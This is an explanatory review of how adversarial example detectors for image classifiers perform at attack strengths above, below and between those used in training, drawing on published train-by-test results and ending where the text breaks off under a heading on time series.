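# How well adversarial example detectors generalise to attack strengths between those seen in training

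## What is an adversarial example detector, and what is attack strength?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine learning classifier get it wrong. The input is usually an image, and the alteration is often too faint for a person to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the classifier GoogLeNet classified it differently.

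An adversarial example detector is a model or statistical test that works alongside the classifier to decide whether an input carries such an alteration. The system can then reject a flagged input or refer it to a person, so the detector does not have to recover the right answer. Defenders commonly build detectors against attacks of one or a few fixed strengths, but a real attack may come at any strength, so it matters in practice whether detection holds at the strengths in between. The answer depends on how "strength" is defined.

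### Measuring the size of a change

A digital image is a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Each number is a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1.

A norm turns the list of changes into a single size. The two norms that matter most here appear in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one number. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), is the largest size an attack may reach in the chosen norm.

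Under an l-infinity budget of 8/255, each of the image's 3,072 numbers may change by at most 8 of the 255 steps in either direction, about 3% of the full range, and all of them may change at once. If they all change by the full amount, the l2 size of the change is (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74. An epsilon is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm and the pixel scale.

The value 8/255 is a convention. *SORA* (2026), a paper on training classifiers to resist attacks, uses it for most of its datasets because earlier work did, but uses 3/255 for greyscale images so that the changes stay imperceptible and do not alter the true class. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) instead looked for the smallest epsilon at which almost every attack succeeded, and found 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. An epsilon that is barely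 sufficient on one dataset can therefore be far more than an attacker needs on another.

### How the common attacks work

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. The classifier's loss L is a number that grows as its answer gets worse, and the gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise it. FGSM moves every value by epsilon in that direction:

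x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the clean image, y is its true class and x′ is the attacked image. The attack computes the gradient only once, at the clean image, so the direction does not depend on epsilon. The FGSM image at 4/255 is therefore exactly halfway between the clean image and the FGSM image at 8/255, unless some pixel has to be clipped to its valid range.

The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats this step many times on a smaller scale. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) moved each pixel value by 1/255 per step, then clipped the image so that no value differed from the original by more than epsilon. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure, usually started from a random point inside the allowed region. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues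 (2017) treated PGD as the standard way to search that region for the most damaging change. Both methods recompute the gradient at each step, so their path can bend, and a PGD image at 4/255 need not lie near the line from the clean image to its counterpart at 8/255. An attacker can also vary the number of steps.

The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) has no fixed budget in its usual form. It looks for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen wrong class t, by minimising

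‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z stands for the logits, the raw class scores that the network computes before it turns them into probabilities, and c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed. f is positive while some other class scores higher than t, and the attack keeps changing the input to reduce it. If the attack confidence kappa (κ) is 0, f stops falling once t draws level. With a larger kappa, f keeps falling until t leads by kappa, which generally takes a larger change. Kappa is therefore a separate measure of attack strength, in units of logits, with no fixed conversion into epsilon.

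The C&W search determines the size of the change, which varies a good deal. When Carlini and Wagner attacked a classifier of handwritten digits without requiring any extra margin, the average l2 change was 1.94 for the easiest wrong class to reach and 6.03 for the hardest. An attacker who only wants the smallest change that works will therefore send a detector attacks of widely varying strength.

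Kurakin and colleagues point out that none of the gradient-sign methods guarantees a misclassification, but they call all the resulting images adversarial. At small budgets, many attacked images may not fool the classifier, and a detector's score depends on whether the experimenters count them.

### Two kinds of detector

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, sorts detectors by whether they are trained on attacked inputs, and calls those that are "supervised". To build a supervised detector, a developer attacks the training images, labels the originals 0 and the attacked copies 1, and trains a binary classifier to tell them apart. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) did this with a small network that reads the image classifier's internal features. *On the (Statistical)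 Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) instead gave the image classifier an extra output class for attacked inputs. In both designs, the developer has to choose which attack to train on and how strong to make it. Developers still often choose a single strength. For example, the detector in *GraphRectify* (2026) is trained on ten-step PGD at 8/255.

An unsupervised detector learns only what clean inputs look like. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) compares the classifier's prediction on an image with its prediction on a simplified copy, which has fewer colour levels or some smoothing, and flags the image if the two differ too much. In *Pulling Back the Curtain*, Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025) attach small networks to a classifier's layers and train them on clean images to separate the classes into clusters, so that an attacked image stands out between them.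 The test from Roth and colleagues adds random noise to the input and measures how the logits change, since noise tends to push an attacked image back towards its true class. At a fixed epsilon, its detection rate barely changed as they raised the number of PGD steps from 10 to 1,000.

Grosse and colleagues also tested whether a batch of inputs could come from the same distribution as clean data. Fifty attacked inputs were often enough for a confident answer, but the test cannot identify which images in the batch were attacked.

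Supervised detectors tend to score better in experiments than unsupervised ones, but *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (2022) warns that supervised results can give a false sense of security, because a defender cannot anticipate which attack will come. The defender cannot anticipate the attack's strength either. An unsupervised detector has no training strengths for a new attack to fall between, but it is still partly affected by this problem because its output changes with epsilon and it needs a cut-off.

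### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors give each input a score and flag the input as adversarial if the score exceeds a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of attacked inputs that it flags. Accuracy is the share of all inputs that it labels correctly as clean or attacked. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of each.

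Suppose a detector produces these scores, with the threshold at 0.5:

| Inputs | Scores | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five clean | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.70 | 1 |
| Five attacked, larger epsilon | 0.35, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 | 4 |
| Five attacked, smaller epsilon | 0.42, 0.44, 0.46, 0.48, 0.49 | 0 |

The false positive rate is 20%. At the larger epsilon, the detection rate and the accuracy are both 80%. At the smaller epsilon, the detection rate is zero and the accuracy is 40%.

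The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Five clean and five attacked inputs make 25 pairs. At the larger epsilon, the attacked input scores higher in 22 of them, an AUC of 0.88. At the smaller epsilon, it scores higher in 20, an AUC of 0.80. The AUC falls only slightly, yet at its existing threshold the detector catches none of the weaker attacks. A threshold of 0.41 would have caught all five with no additional false alarms, but the defender would have had to know to set it there. Papers that report only AUC can hide this failure.

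A detection rate means little without a false positive rate, because a detector that flags every input catches every attack. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports 100% detection on handwritten digits at every l2 budget, but the false positive rate rises from under 3% at budgets up to 0.2 to about 17% at 1.0 and 80% at 3.0. When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. If 100 inputs in 100,000 are attacks, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate raises 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

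### Two meanings of "strong"

Papers use "strong" for two different properties of an attack, which makes their results harder to compare. A strong attack can be one that damages the classifier more, as when Roth and colleagues write that epsilon "controls the attack strength". It can also be one that is hard to detect. Metzen and colleagues lean towards this second usage, since their stronger adversaries fool the classifier on most images and also evade the detector.

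Raising epsilon usually makes an attack more damaging to the classifier but also easier to detect, because a larger change leaves more of a trace. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that PGD cut the accuracy of a defended image classifier to 76% at an epsilon of 2/255 and to 59% at 20/255. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used software package for attacks, notes that a larger epsilon makes the classifier more likely to make a mistake but also makes the tampering easier for people to see.

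Neither tendency always holds. Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM halved an ImageNet classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budgets they tried, then did little further damage until epsilon reached 32/255. Because "strength" has two meanings, the same finding may appear as "detectors generalise to weaker attacks" in one paper and "detectors generalise to stronger attacks" in another. Naming the setting and its value, as in "PGD at 4/255" or "C&W with kappa of 20", is safer.

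### Strengths between and beyond the trained ones

Consider a supervised detector whose training set contains PGD attacks at 2/255 and 8/255, and no others.

| Epsilon | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | test only | training | test only | training | test only |
| Name | downward extrapolation | | interpolation | | upward extrapolation |

Interpolation means detection at a strength between two training strengths, here 4/255. Extrapolation means detection outside the training range, either below it at 1/255 or above it at 16/255. Strengths kept out of training are called held-out strengths. Training on attacks both weaker and stronger than 4/255 does not guarantee that detection at 4/255 will be easy, because nothing in the training procedure enforces how the detector's score behaves between the training strengths.

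The defender can't control which column of the table an attack falls into. Even a static attacker, who targets the classifier and ignores the detector, chooses epsilon for their own reasons, perhaps to keep the change invisible or to make sure the attack works. An adaptive attacker takes the detector into account. They can add a term to the attack's objective that rewards a "clean" verdict, so that each step works against both the classifier and the detector, and they can also search for the strength at which detection is poorest. Aldahdooh and colleagues grade attackers by what they know about the detector, from nothing, through its general type, to its full design and training data. Results against static attackers are best read as an upper limit on a detector's performance, and *DRIFT* labels its own results that way.

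Some detectors are tested at only a few attack strengths. Mizrahi and colleagues evaluate theirs at two l-infinity budgets, 8/255 and 16/255, and run C&W only with kappa at 0, though they also test adaptive attacks. In the related field of classifier robustness, *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) presents evidence that evaluation at one fixed epsilon is brittle, but the standard leaderboard still reports accuracy at fixed budgets. Good results at 8/255 and 16/255 do not show how the same detector would perform at 12/255, or at 4/255, where the classifier may already be failing.

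## How well does a detector trained at one strength detect attacks at another?

Researchers train a separate detector at each of several strengths, then test every detector at all of those strengths. The results form a train-by-test matrix, a table with training strengths along one side and test strengths along the other. Every cell off the diagonal, where the two strengths differ, measures extrapolation, because a single training strength doesn't form a range that a test strength could fall within. Interpolation requires at least two training strengths, so this kind of matrix doesn't measure it directly.

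The matrices show how a detector responds when the strength of an attack changes but its type stays the same. Detectors trained on attacks with a small epsilon usually work at larger ones, while detectors trained at a large epsilon usually do badly at smaller ones.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Metzen and colleagues published a matrix for CIFAR-10 in 2017. Their classifier, a 32-layer residual network (ResNet, a standard design for image recognition), labelled 91.3% of clean test images correctly. They froze the classifier and attached a small detector network to one of its middle layers. The detector's score is its estimated probability that an image is adversarial. They trained the detector for 20 passes through a set of 45,000 images and one attacked copy of each.

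They varied the strength of FGSM, BIM, and a version of BIM that limits the l2 size of the change. The l-infinity budgets were 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the 0–255 scale, or 1/255 to 4/255. The l2 budgets were 20, 40, 60 and 80. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, an l2 budget of 20 changes each value by about 0.4 of a colour step, and a budget of 80 by about 1.4. These attacks are weak by later standards. RobustBench, a public benchmark that ranks classifiers by their resistance to attack, uses 8/255 in its most commonly reported CIFAR-10 test (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2021), which is twice the largest l-infinity budget in the matrix.

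Metzen and colleagues tested detectors against a static attacker, using a test set that contained every image twice, once clean and once attacked. When the training and test strengths (epsilon) matched, detector accuracy exceeded 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%. Detectors trained at a small epsilon also worked reasonably well at larger ones, but those trained at a large epsilon did not generalise well to smaller ones.

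### A detector that failed at its own training strength

The same team repeated the experiment on larger photographs, using ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes with 10,000 training images and 500 test images. The classifier was VGG16, an older network without the ResNet's shortcut connections between layers. The l-infinity budgets were 2, 4 and 6, and the l2 budgets were 400, 800 and 1,200. These l2 budgets are much larger than those for CIFAR-10, but an image at VGG16's usual input size has 224 × 224 × 3, or 150,528, values. Spread evenly, a budget of 400 changes each value by about one colour step, and a budget of 1,200 by about three.

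The matrix showed roughly the same pattern as before, with one odd result. Detectors tested at their own training strength reached 85% accuracy or more, except the one trained on the l2 version of BIM at a budget of 400, which never got above chance. The attack at 400 does leave a trace that this kind of detector can use, because the detector trained at 1,200 detected it with 78% accuracy. With 500 test images and their attacked copies, the sampling error on that figure is only a point or two, so it can't be luck.

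The trace was therefore present at 400, but training had failed to find it. Metzen and colleagues suggest that the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the detector's weights, may get stuck when the pattern is very subtle, and that a different detector design or different training settings might do better.

In any matrix of training strengths against test strengths, a low score for a faint attack may mean either that the attack is hard to distinguish from clean data or that training went badly. The score of a detector trained at that same strength is not enough to tell which. Below some strength, training may produce no working detector, which limits the advice one might draw from the general pattern, to train on the weakest attack available. That threshold depends on the detector and the optimiser as well as the attack.

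### What "weaker adversaries" means

According to the abstract of the same paper, detectors "generalize to similar and weaker adversaries". If "weaker" means a smaller epsilon, this appears to contradict the matrix, where detectors trained at a large epsilon failed at small ones.

The claim refers to types of attack. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, Metzen and colleagues set each attack to the smallest epsilon that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, so that all the attacks did similar damage. They then trained detectors on one type of attack and tested them on another. Detectors trained on BIM worked well on FGSM, but not vice versa. FGSM is the "weaker" attack here because it is easier to detect at a similar level of damage.

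They found a similar imbalance on ImageNet with DeepFool, an attack that estimates where the nearest class boundary lies, moves the image towards it and repeats until the classifier's prediction changes. A detector trained on FGSM had 89% accuracy on FGSM but 61% on the l2 version of DeepFool. One trained on the l2 version of DeepFool had 85% accuracy on that attack and 84% on FGSM. This pattern did not hold on CIFAR-10, where detectors trained on DeepFool did not generalise well to other attacks.

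In both findings, detectors trained on attacks that are hard to detect tend to work on attacks that are easier to detect. Attacks with a small epsilon are usually harder to detect than those with a large one, and BIM is usually harder to detect than FGSM. A defender who read only the abstract might train at the largest epsilon available, which works worst in the matrix.

### How large the asymmetry is

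In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) published complete matrices for three datasets. Their detector takes the image and its saliency map, which records how sensitive the classifier's output is to each pixel. They reasoned that an attack that changes the classifier's answer also changes which pixels affect that answer most, so the map looks wrong for the image.

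They trained and tested at four strengths, labelled 1 to 4, on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They give no pixel scale for these labels and use the same ones for l-infinity and l2 attacks, so it is safest to treat them as an order from weakest to strongest. For FGSM on CIFAR-10, the accuracies were:

| | Trained at 1 | Trained at 2 | Trained at 3 | Trained at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
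| Tested at 1 | 89% | 75% | 61% | 58% |
| Tested at 2 | 91% | 95% | 86% | 81% |
| Tested at 3 | 90% | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Tested at 4 | 91% | 92% | 99% | 100% |

The detector trained at strength 4 had perfect accuracy at that strength, but its accuracy fell steadily as the attack weakened, to 58% at strength 1. If its false positive rate was near the 2% that Zhang and colleagues report for FGSM on CIFAR-10, it detected only about 18% of the attacked images at strength 1. The detector trained at strength 1 had an accuracy between 89% and 91% at every strength.

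The same contrast appears in all six of their matrices for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which cover FGSM and two versions of BIM. Detectors trained at the strongest setting were 58% to 70% accurate at the weakest, while those trained at the weakest were 90% to 97% accurate at the strongest.

However, training on the weakest attack reduces accuracy at strength 4, where the FGSM detector trained at strength 1 made errors on 9% of inputs and the one trained at strength 4 made none. Detectors trained at strengths 1 and 2 both average about 90% accuracy over the four strengths, but their worst-case accuracies are 89% and 75% respectively. The worst case is what matters if an attacker can choose the strength.

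On ten ImageNet classes the pattern was less regular. FGSM behaved as before: a detector trained at strength 3 had 60% accuracy at strength 1, and one trained at 1 had 89% at strength 3. With the l-infinity version of BIM the gap nearly vanished, as a detector trained at strength 3 still had 82% accuracy at strength 1, against 85% for one trained there. With the l2 version the usual order reversed:

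| | Trained at 1 | Trained at 2 | Trained at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested at 1 | 75% | 79% | 79% |
| Tested at 2 | 69% | 88% | 88% |
| Tested at 3 | 69% | 92% | 92% |

The detector trained on the faintest attack was the worst of the three at every strength, including the one it was trained on. The test set again had only 500 clean images, so the difference between 75% and 79% is small enough to doubt, but the difference between 69% and 92% is too large to dismiss. This result resembles the failure at an l2 budget of 400 in Metzen and colleagues' experiment, which used the same kind of attack, the same classifier design and a similar selection of ImageNet classes. Poor training at the faintest strength would explain both results, although Zhang and colleagues do not test this.

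### A sudden collapse below the training strength

In those matrices accuracy declines by degrees. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, found a much sharper drop. Their detector is a separate binary classifier that works on the raw image and uses none of the original classifier's internal features. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at an epsilon of 0.03, slightly under 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and tested it at four values:

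| Test epsilon | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacked images detected | 0.30% | 99.97% | 100% | 100% |

The false positive rate was 0.04% at every epsilon, because clean images do not depend on epsilon. Detection was almost perfect at the training strength and at ten times that strength, but almost absent at a third of it. Gong and colleagues report similar results on MNIST and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They also note that the detection rate was near either 1 or 0 in all their experiments.

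For a given image, the FGSM versions at different strengths lie along a straight line, apart from clipping, so the one at 0.01 is a third of the way from the clean image to the one at 0.03. For nearly every test image, the detector's verdict changes from "clean" to "adversarial" somewhere between those two strengths. With only four test values, the experiment can't distinguish a detector that changes its verdict at 0.012 from one that changes at 0.028, though the first would be far more useful.

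Attack strength mattered more here than the choice between closely related attacks. Detectors trained on FGSM also worked on a targeted version of it, which pushes the image towards a chosen class, and vice versa. They failed on the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which alters one pixel at a time. Reducing epsilon threefold harmed this detector's performance about as much as switching to an unrelated attack.

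Gong and colleagues suggest that the attacked images made with a smaller epsilon are a "superset" of those made with a larger one. This cannot be literally true, since FGSM at 0.01 and FGSM at 0.03 produce different images. It is more plausible that a detector boundary that separates clean images from faint attacks will also separate them from strong attacks along the same direction. Their table only partly supports this, because it covers a single training strength and doesn't test whether a detector trained at 0.01 would catch all stronger attacks. The results from Zhang and colleagues support the idea for FGSM but count against it for the l2 version of BIM on ImageNet.

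### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

The matrices above report accuracy or detection rates. When these are low, the AUC shows whether the detector no longer ranks attacked images above clean ones or its threshold is in the wrong place.

Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021) reported both measures in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*. They passed clean images and their attacked copies through a classifier, measured how much each layer's output differed between the two, and attached a small detector to a sensitive layer, meaning one where the difference was large. On VGG19, a deeper relative of VGG16, a detector on a sensitive layer generalised better between attack strengths than one on a less sensitive layer.

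Sterneck and colleagues trained detectors on PGD at five settings. Three had an epsilon of 0.125 with 7, 20 or 100 steps, and two had an epsilon of 8.0 with 40 or 200 steps, each much larger. They do not state the pixel scale, and neither usual scale fits well, because 8.0 exceeds the whole range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 0.125 is an eighth of a colour level if they run from 0 to 255. Whatever the scale, the larger epsilon is 64 times the smaller, and they tested nothing in between.

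The asymmetry was clear in the AUC. On CIFAR-10 with VGG19, the detector trained on the weakest setting (7 steps, epsilon 0.125) had an AUC of 1.000 at all five settings. The detector trained on the strongest (200 steps, epsilon 8.0) had an AUC of 0.618 on the weakest. With ResNet18 as the classifier, the corresponding AUC was 0.500, no better than guessing. A detector that gives every input the same score has an AUC of exactly 0.500, and this value appears in several cells of the ResNet18 matrix. These detectors may therefore have become stuck at one output, in which case no threshold could separate attacked inputs from clean ones.

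The number of steps had a similar, milder effect when epsilon stayed the same. The VGG19 detector trained on 100-step PGD had an AUC of 0.901 on 7-step PGD, while the one trained on 7-step PGD had an AUC of 1.000 on 100-step PGD. Seven steps of 0.007 can move a pixel value by at most 0.049 from its random starting point, which is less than half the budget of 0.125. The 7-step attack is therefore weaker in practice, even though its epsilon is the same.

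Another of their detectors failed only at the threshold. They trained it on FGSM with an epsilon of 3 and tested it on PGD, changing the type and the strength of the attack together:

| PGD steps | Epsilon | AUC | Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.999 | 50.4% |
| 20 | 0.125 | 1.000 | 100% |
| 40 | 8.0 | 1.000 | 98.1% |
| 200 | 8.0 | 1.000 | 100% |

For the weakest attack, the detector ranked attacked images above clean ones almost perfectly, but its decisions were barely better than guessing. Sterneck and colleagues found that about 99% of clean images scored between 0.000001 and 0.001, and over 99% of attacked images scored above 0.001. Nearly all the attacked images still scored below the 0.5 threshold, so the detector passed them as clean. A threshold of 0.001 would have given over 99% accuracy.

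They chose that threshold after looking at the scores for this particular attack, which a defender cannot do in advance. How to set a threshold is a question of test design. But the example shows that accuracy can collapse without the signal disappearing. Gong and colleagues' detection rate of 0.30% at an epsilon of 0.01 may be the same kind of failure, but they report no AUC, so we can't tell from their table.

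In the reverse experiment, a detector trained on 7-step PGD with an epsilon of 0.125 had an AUC of 1 and 99.8% accuracy on FGSM at every epsilon from 0.3 to 5.0.

Sterneck and colleagues use the term "one-way transferability" for the general pattern that a detector trained at one strength catches stronger attacks but misses weaker ones. In their account, the detector learns to treat the level of disturbance caused by the training attack as adversarial, so weaker attacks fall below that level and pass as clean. The account assumes that the disturbance grows steadily with strength and stays the same in kind, so the disturbance at an intermediate strength should fall between those at lower and higher strengths.

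### Whether the missed attacks do harm

A missed attack at low strength matters less if the classifier still gives the right answer. Grosse and colleagues added an output class for adversarial inputs and found that when small changes let an attacked image escape detection, the model often still classified it correctly. Metzen and colleagues count every attacked image in their matrices, whether or not it fooled the classifier, so the poor results at small epsilons partly reflect images the classifier still got right.

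Missing a weak attack can still matter, because "weak" in a train-by-test matrix means only that the setting is lower than the others. The weakest PGD setting in Sterneck and colleagues' experiments cut ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.3% to 0.21%. If a detector trained at the strongest settings failed to recognise this attack, it would let through inputs that almost always fool the classifier.

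### Exceptions above the training strength

Detectors trained on weak attacks sometimes fail on stronger ones too. Sterneck and colleagues trained a detector for CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR, on their weakest PGD setting. Against attacks computed directly on the classifier, its AUC was at least 0.999 at every strength they tested. They then transferred attacks computed on a different network, as an attacker without access to the classifier would have to do. The AUC fell to 0.364 at the weakest setting, 0.252 with more steps and 0 at both settings with an epsilon of 8.0. An AUC of 0 means that every clean image scored higher than every attacked one. On CIFAR-10 the same procedure gave an AUC of 1 throughout, so the failure is specific to the harder dataset, but its cause is unclear. Changing the source network probably caused the initial drop, and higher attack strength made it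 worse.

A detector designed around a maximum budget can also perform worse on attacks above that budget. The method in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* detected at least 98.8% of attacks on the full ImageNet classification task at l2 budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, and its false positive rate was under 55% at a budget of 1.0. Clean images are the same at every budget, so a false positive rate that changes with the budget implies that the detector's rule depends on the budget it assumes. The paper also acknowledges false negatives when an attacker's real budget is large. The one-way pattern is best established for supervised detectors facing attacks computed directly on the classifier they protect.

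### Evidence from current detectors

Sterneck and colleagues encouraged other researchers to report how well detectors transfer across a range of strong and weak attacks, but several recent papers test transfer across types of attack instead. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) reports results for every train-test pairing of eight attack algorithms. Its detector, trained on FGSM alone, averaged 99.80% accuracy on other gradient-based attacks. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector trained on a single-step gradient attack and PGD that was 93.5% to 97.5% accurate on four other attacks. *GraphRectify*'s detector was trained at 8/255, and the final version was selected by its results at that same strength. Its final tests vary the type of attack and the number of steps, from 1 to 100. High scores across attack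 types are weak evidence of transfer across epsilon. For example, Gong and colleagues' detector transferred to a related algorithm but failed at a third of its training strength.

Other recent work varies epsilon only in testing. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), a paper on constructing attacks, tests a detector called EPS-AD on unseen attacks. The detector's average AUC was 0.94 at 8/255 and 16/255 and notably lower at 4/255. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tests another detector at epsilons from 0.01 to 0.1, using a 110-layer CIFAR-10 classifier. This second detector combines two scores, and in several cases one improved as epsilon grew while the other got worse.

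Sweeps like these vary the test strength but keep the detector's training fixed. A low score at 4/255 could therefore mean that faint attacks are hard for any detector, or that this detector's training did not suit them. Telling which would require training a second detector at 4/255. None of these 2025 and 2026 papers crosses training epsilon with test epsilon. The direct evidence for the asymmetry comes from experiments published between 2017 and 2021, on classifiers of that period. It is not known whether the asymmetry is as large, or even runs in the same direction, for current classifiers.

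## Are stronger attacks always easier to detect?

Sterneck and colleagues explain one-way transfer by assuming that a stronger attack leaves more of the same trace. If this is true for a detector, its detection rate can only rise with attack strength, so a detector that works at the weakest strength it was trained on would also work at every higher strength, including those between the trained ones.

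In most tests that keep the detector fixed and vary only the strength of the attack, stronger attacks are easier to detect. The exceptions come mainly from detectors whose score depends on something a strong attack can remove, such as the classifier's uncertainty.

### A pixel test swept over fifty strengths

*Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues, 2018) tests the most closely spaced attack strengths. It uses a method from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. Hiding a message slightly changes individual pixel values, much as an attack does, and a changed pixel tends to fit its surroundings less well.

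Their detector predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours, adding half of each of the four adjacent values and subtracting a quarter of each of the four diagonal ones. The score is a weighted average of the gaps between actual and predicted values, with more weight on pixels in smooth areas, where prediction is easier. They set the threshold at the highest score among 50,000 clean MNIST training images, so they used no attacked images to fit the detector. It raised no false alarms on clean test images.

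They then ran PGD at every epsilon from 0.01 to 0.50 in steps of 0.01, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They attacked two classifiers: an ordinary one, and one that had been through adversarial training, which means learning to classify attacked images correctly. These are some of the detection rates:

| Epsilon | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
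| Attacks on the ordinary classifier | 0% | 52.9% | 98.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attacks on the adversarially trained classifier | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 84.8% | 99.9% |

Detection rates don't fall in either row as epsilon increases, but they rise at very different attack strengths. At an epsilon of 0.30, the same detector catches every attack on one classifier and fewer than one in twenty on the other. Schöttle and colleagues found that attacks on the adversarially trained classifier change more pixels, and do so more evenly, so each pixel stays closer to the value predicted from its neighbours. Epsilon alone therefore doesn't determine how detectable an attack is, even for a fixed detector and attack algorithm.

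The top of this range is also unrealistic, because an attacker with an epsilon of 0.5 could turn every pixel the same mid-grey and erase the digit.

### A weak middle in the whole system

A defender usually cares how well the detector and the classifier work together. Schöttle and colleagues gave the classifier every image that the detector did not flag, and counted an attacked image as handled if the detector flagged it or the classifier labelled it correctly. With the ordinary classifier, accuracy on this measure never fell below 50%.

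That low point must lie at a fairly small epsilon, but not the smallest, even though the detection rate never falls as epsilon increases. When epsilon is close to zero, the classifier still gets nearly everything right, and from 0.17 upwards, the detector catches every attack. In between, some attacks are strong enough to fool the classifier but too weak to be detected.

With the adversarially trained classifier, the combined accuracy never fell below 96%. The detector misses 68% of attacks at an epsilon of 0.35, so the classifier must label about 94% of the missed images correctly to maintain that accuracy. The paper's text describes detection for this classifier as perfect above 0.31, but its table gives 13.7% at 0.33.

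Roth and colleagues looked for the same trade-off with their noise-based test. They varied attack strength by changing epsilon and by retaining each pixel's change with probability q, otherwise resetting it to zero. Detection rose with both epsilon and q. Their method also tries to recover the original class of a flagged image, and these corrections made up for the classifier's falling accuracy across the whole range they tested, so performance did not dip at intermediate strengths. However, they set the thresholds using attacked images as well as clean ones.

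### Driving scenes and a small reversal

Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, built a detector for a network that labels every pixel in a car camera's image by object type and estimates how far away each point is. The outline of a parked van should appear in the same place in the photograph, the label map and the distance map. The detector compares the edges in each pair of these and raises an alarm if at least two of the three pairs match less well than a threshold allows.

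They trained the network on clean driving images and set the thresholds on clean images, aiming for a 5% false positive rate. Attacks still influenced the design, because they chose the version of the detector that best caught FGSM attacks on KITTI, a set of driving images. They then tested that version unchanged on a second set, Cityscapes. Epsilon here is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, apparently on the 0–255 scale.

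| Epsilon | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Gaussian noise, KITTI | 6% | 12% | 49% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| FGSM, KITTI | 6% | 11% | 42% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD, KITTI | 6% | 5% | 31% | 71% | 96% | 91% |
| PGD, Cityscapes | 10% | 37% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

At an epsilon of 1 on KITTI, the detector flags attacked images hardly more often than clean ones. Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that PGD attacks with an epsilon of 4 or below can badly mislead the network without being detected. They describe detection as reliable from 8 upwards. This holds for the gradient-based attacks on Cityscapes, but on KITTI the detector still misses 29% of PGD attacks.

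The detector responds about as strongly to random noise as to FGSM. It seems to measure how much a perturbation disrupts the network's outputs, whether or not the perturbation is an attack. Its score should therefore rise with epsilon, because larger perturbations generally disrupt the outputs more.

Yet detection of PGD on KITTI falls from 96% to 91% as attack strength rises from 16 to 32. The test set has only 200 images, so the drop is about ten images, and chance could account for some of it. Detection also fell by 2 to 6 points in three other versions of the attack that also targeted the distance estimates, though these were tested on the same 200 images. When the attack targeted only the distance estimates, detection stayed at 100%. Klingner and colleagues don't explain the drop. It is too small to worry a defender, but it shows that even a detector that responds to damage need not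 keep improving as attacks get stronger.

### Time series, and a detector that had it backwards

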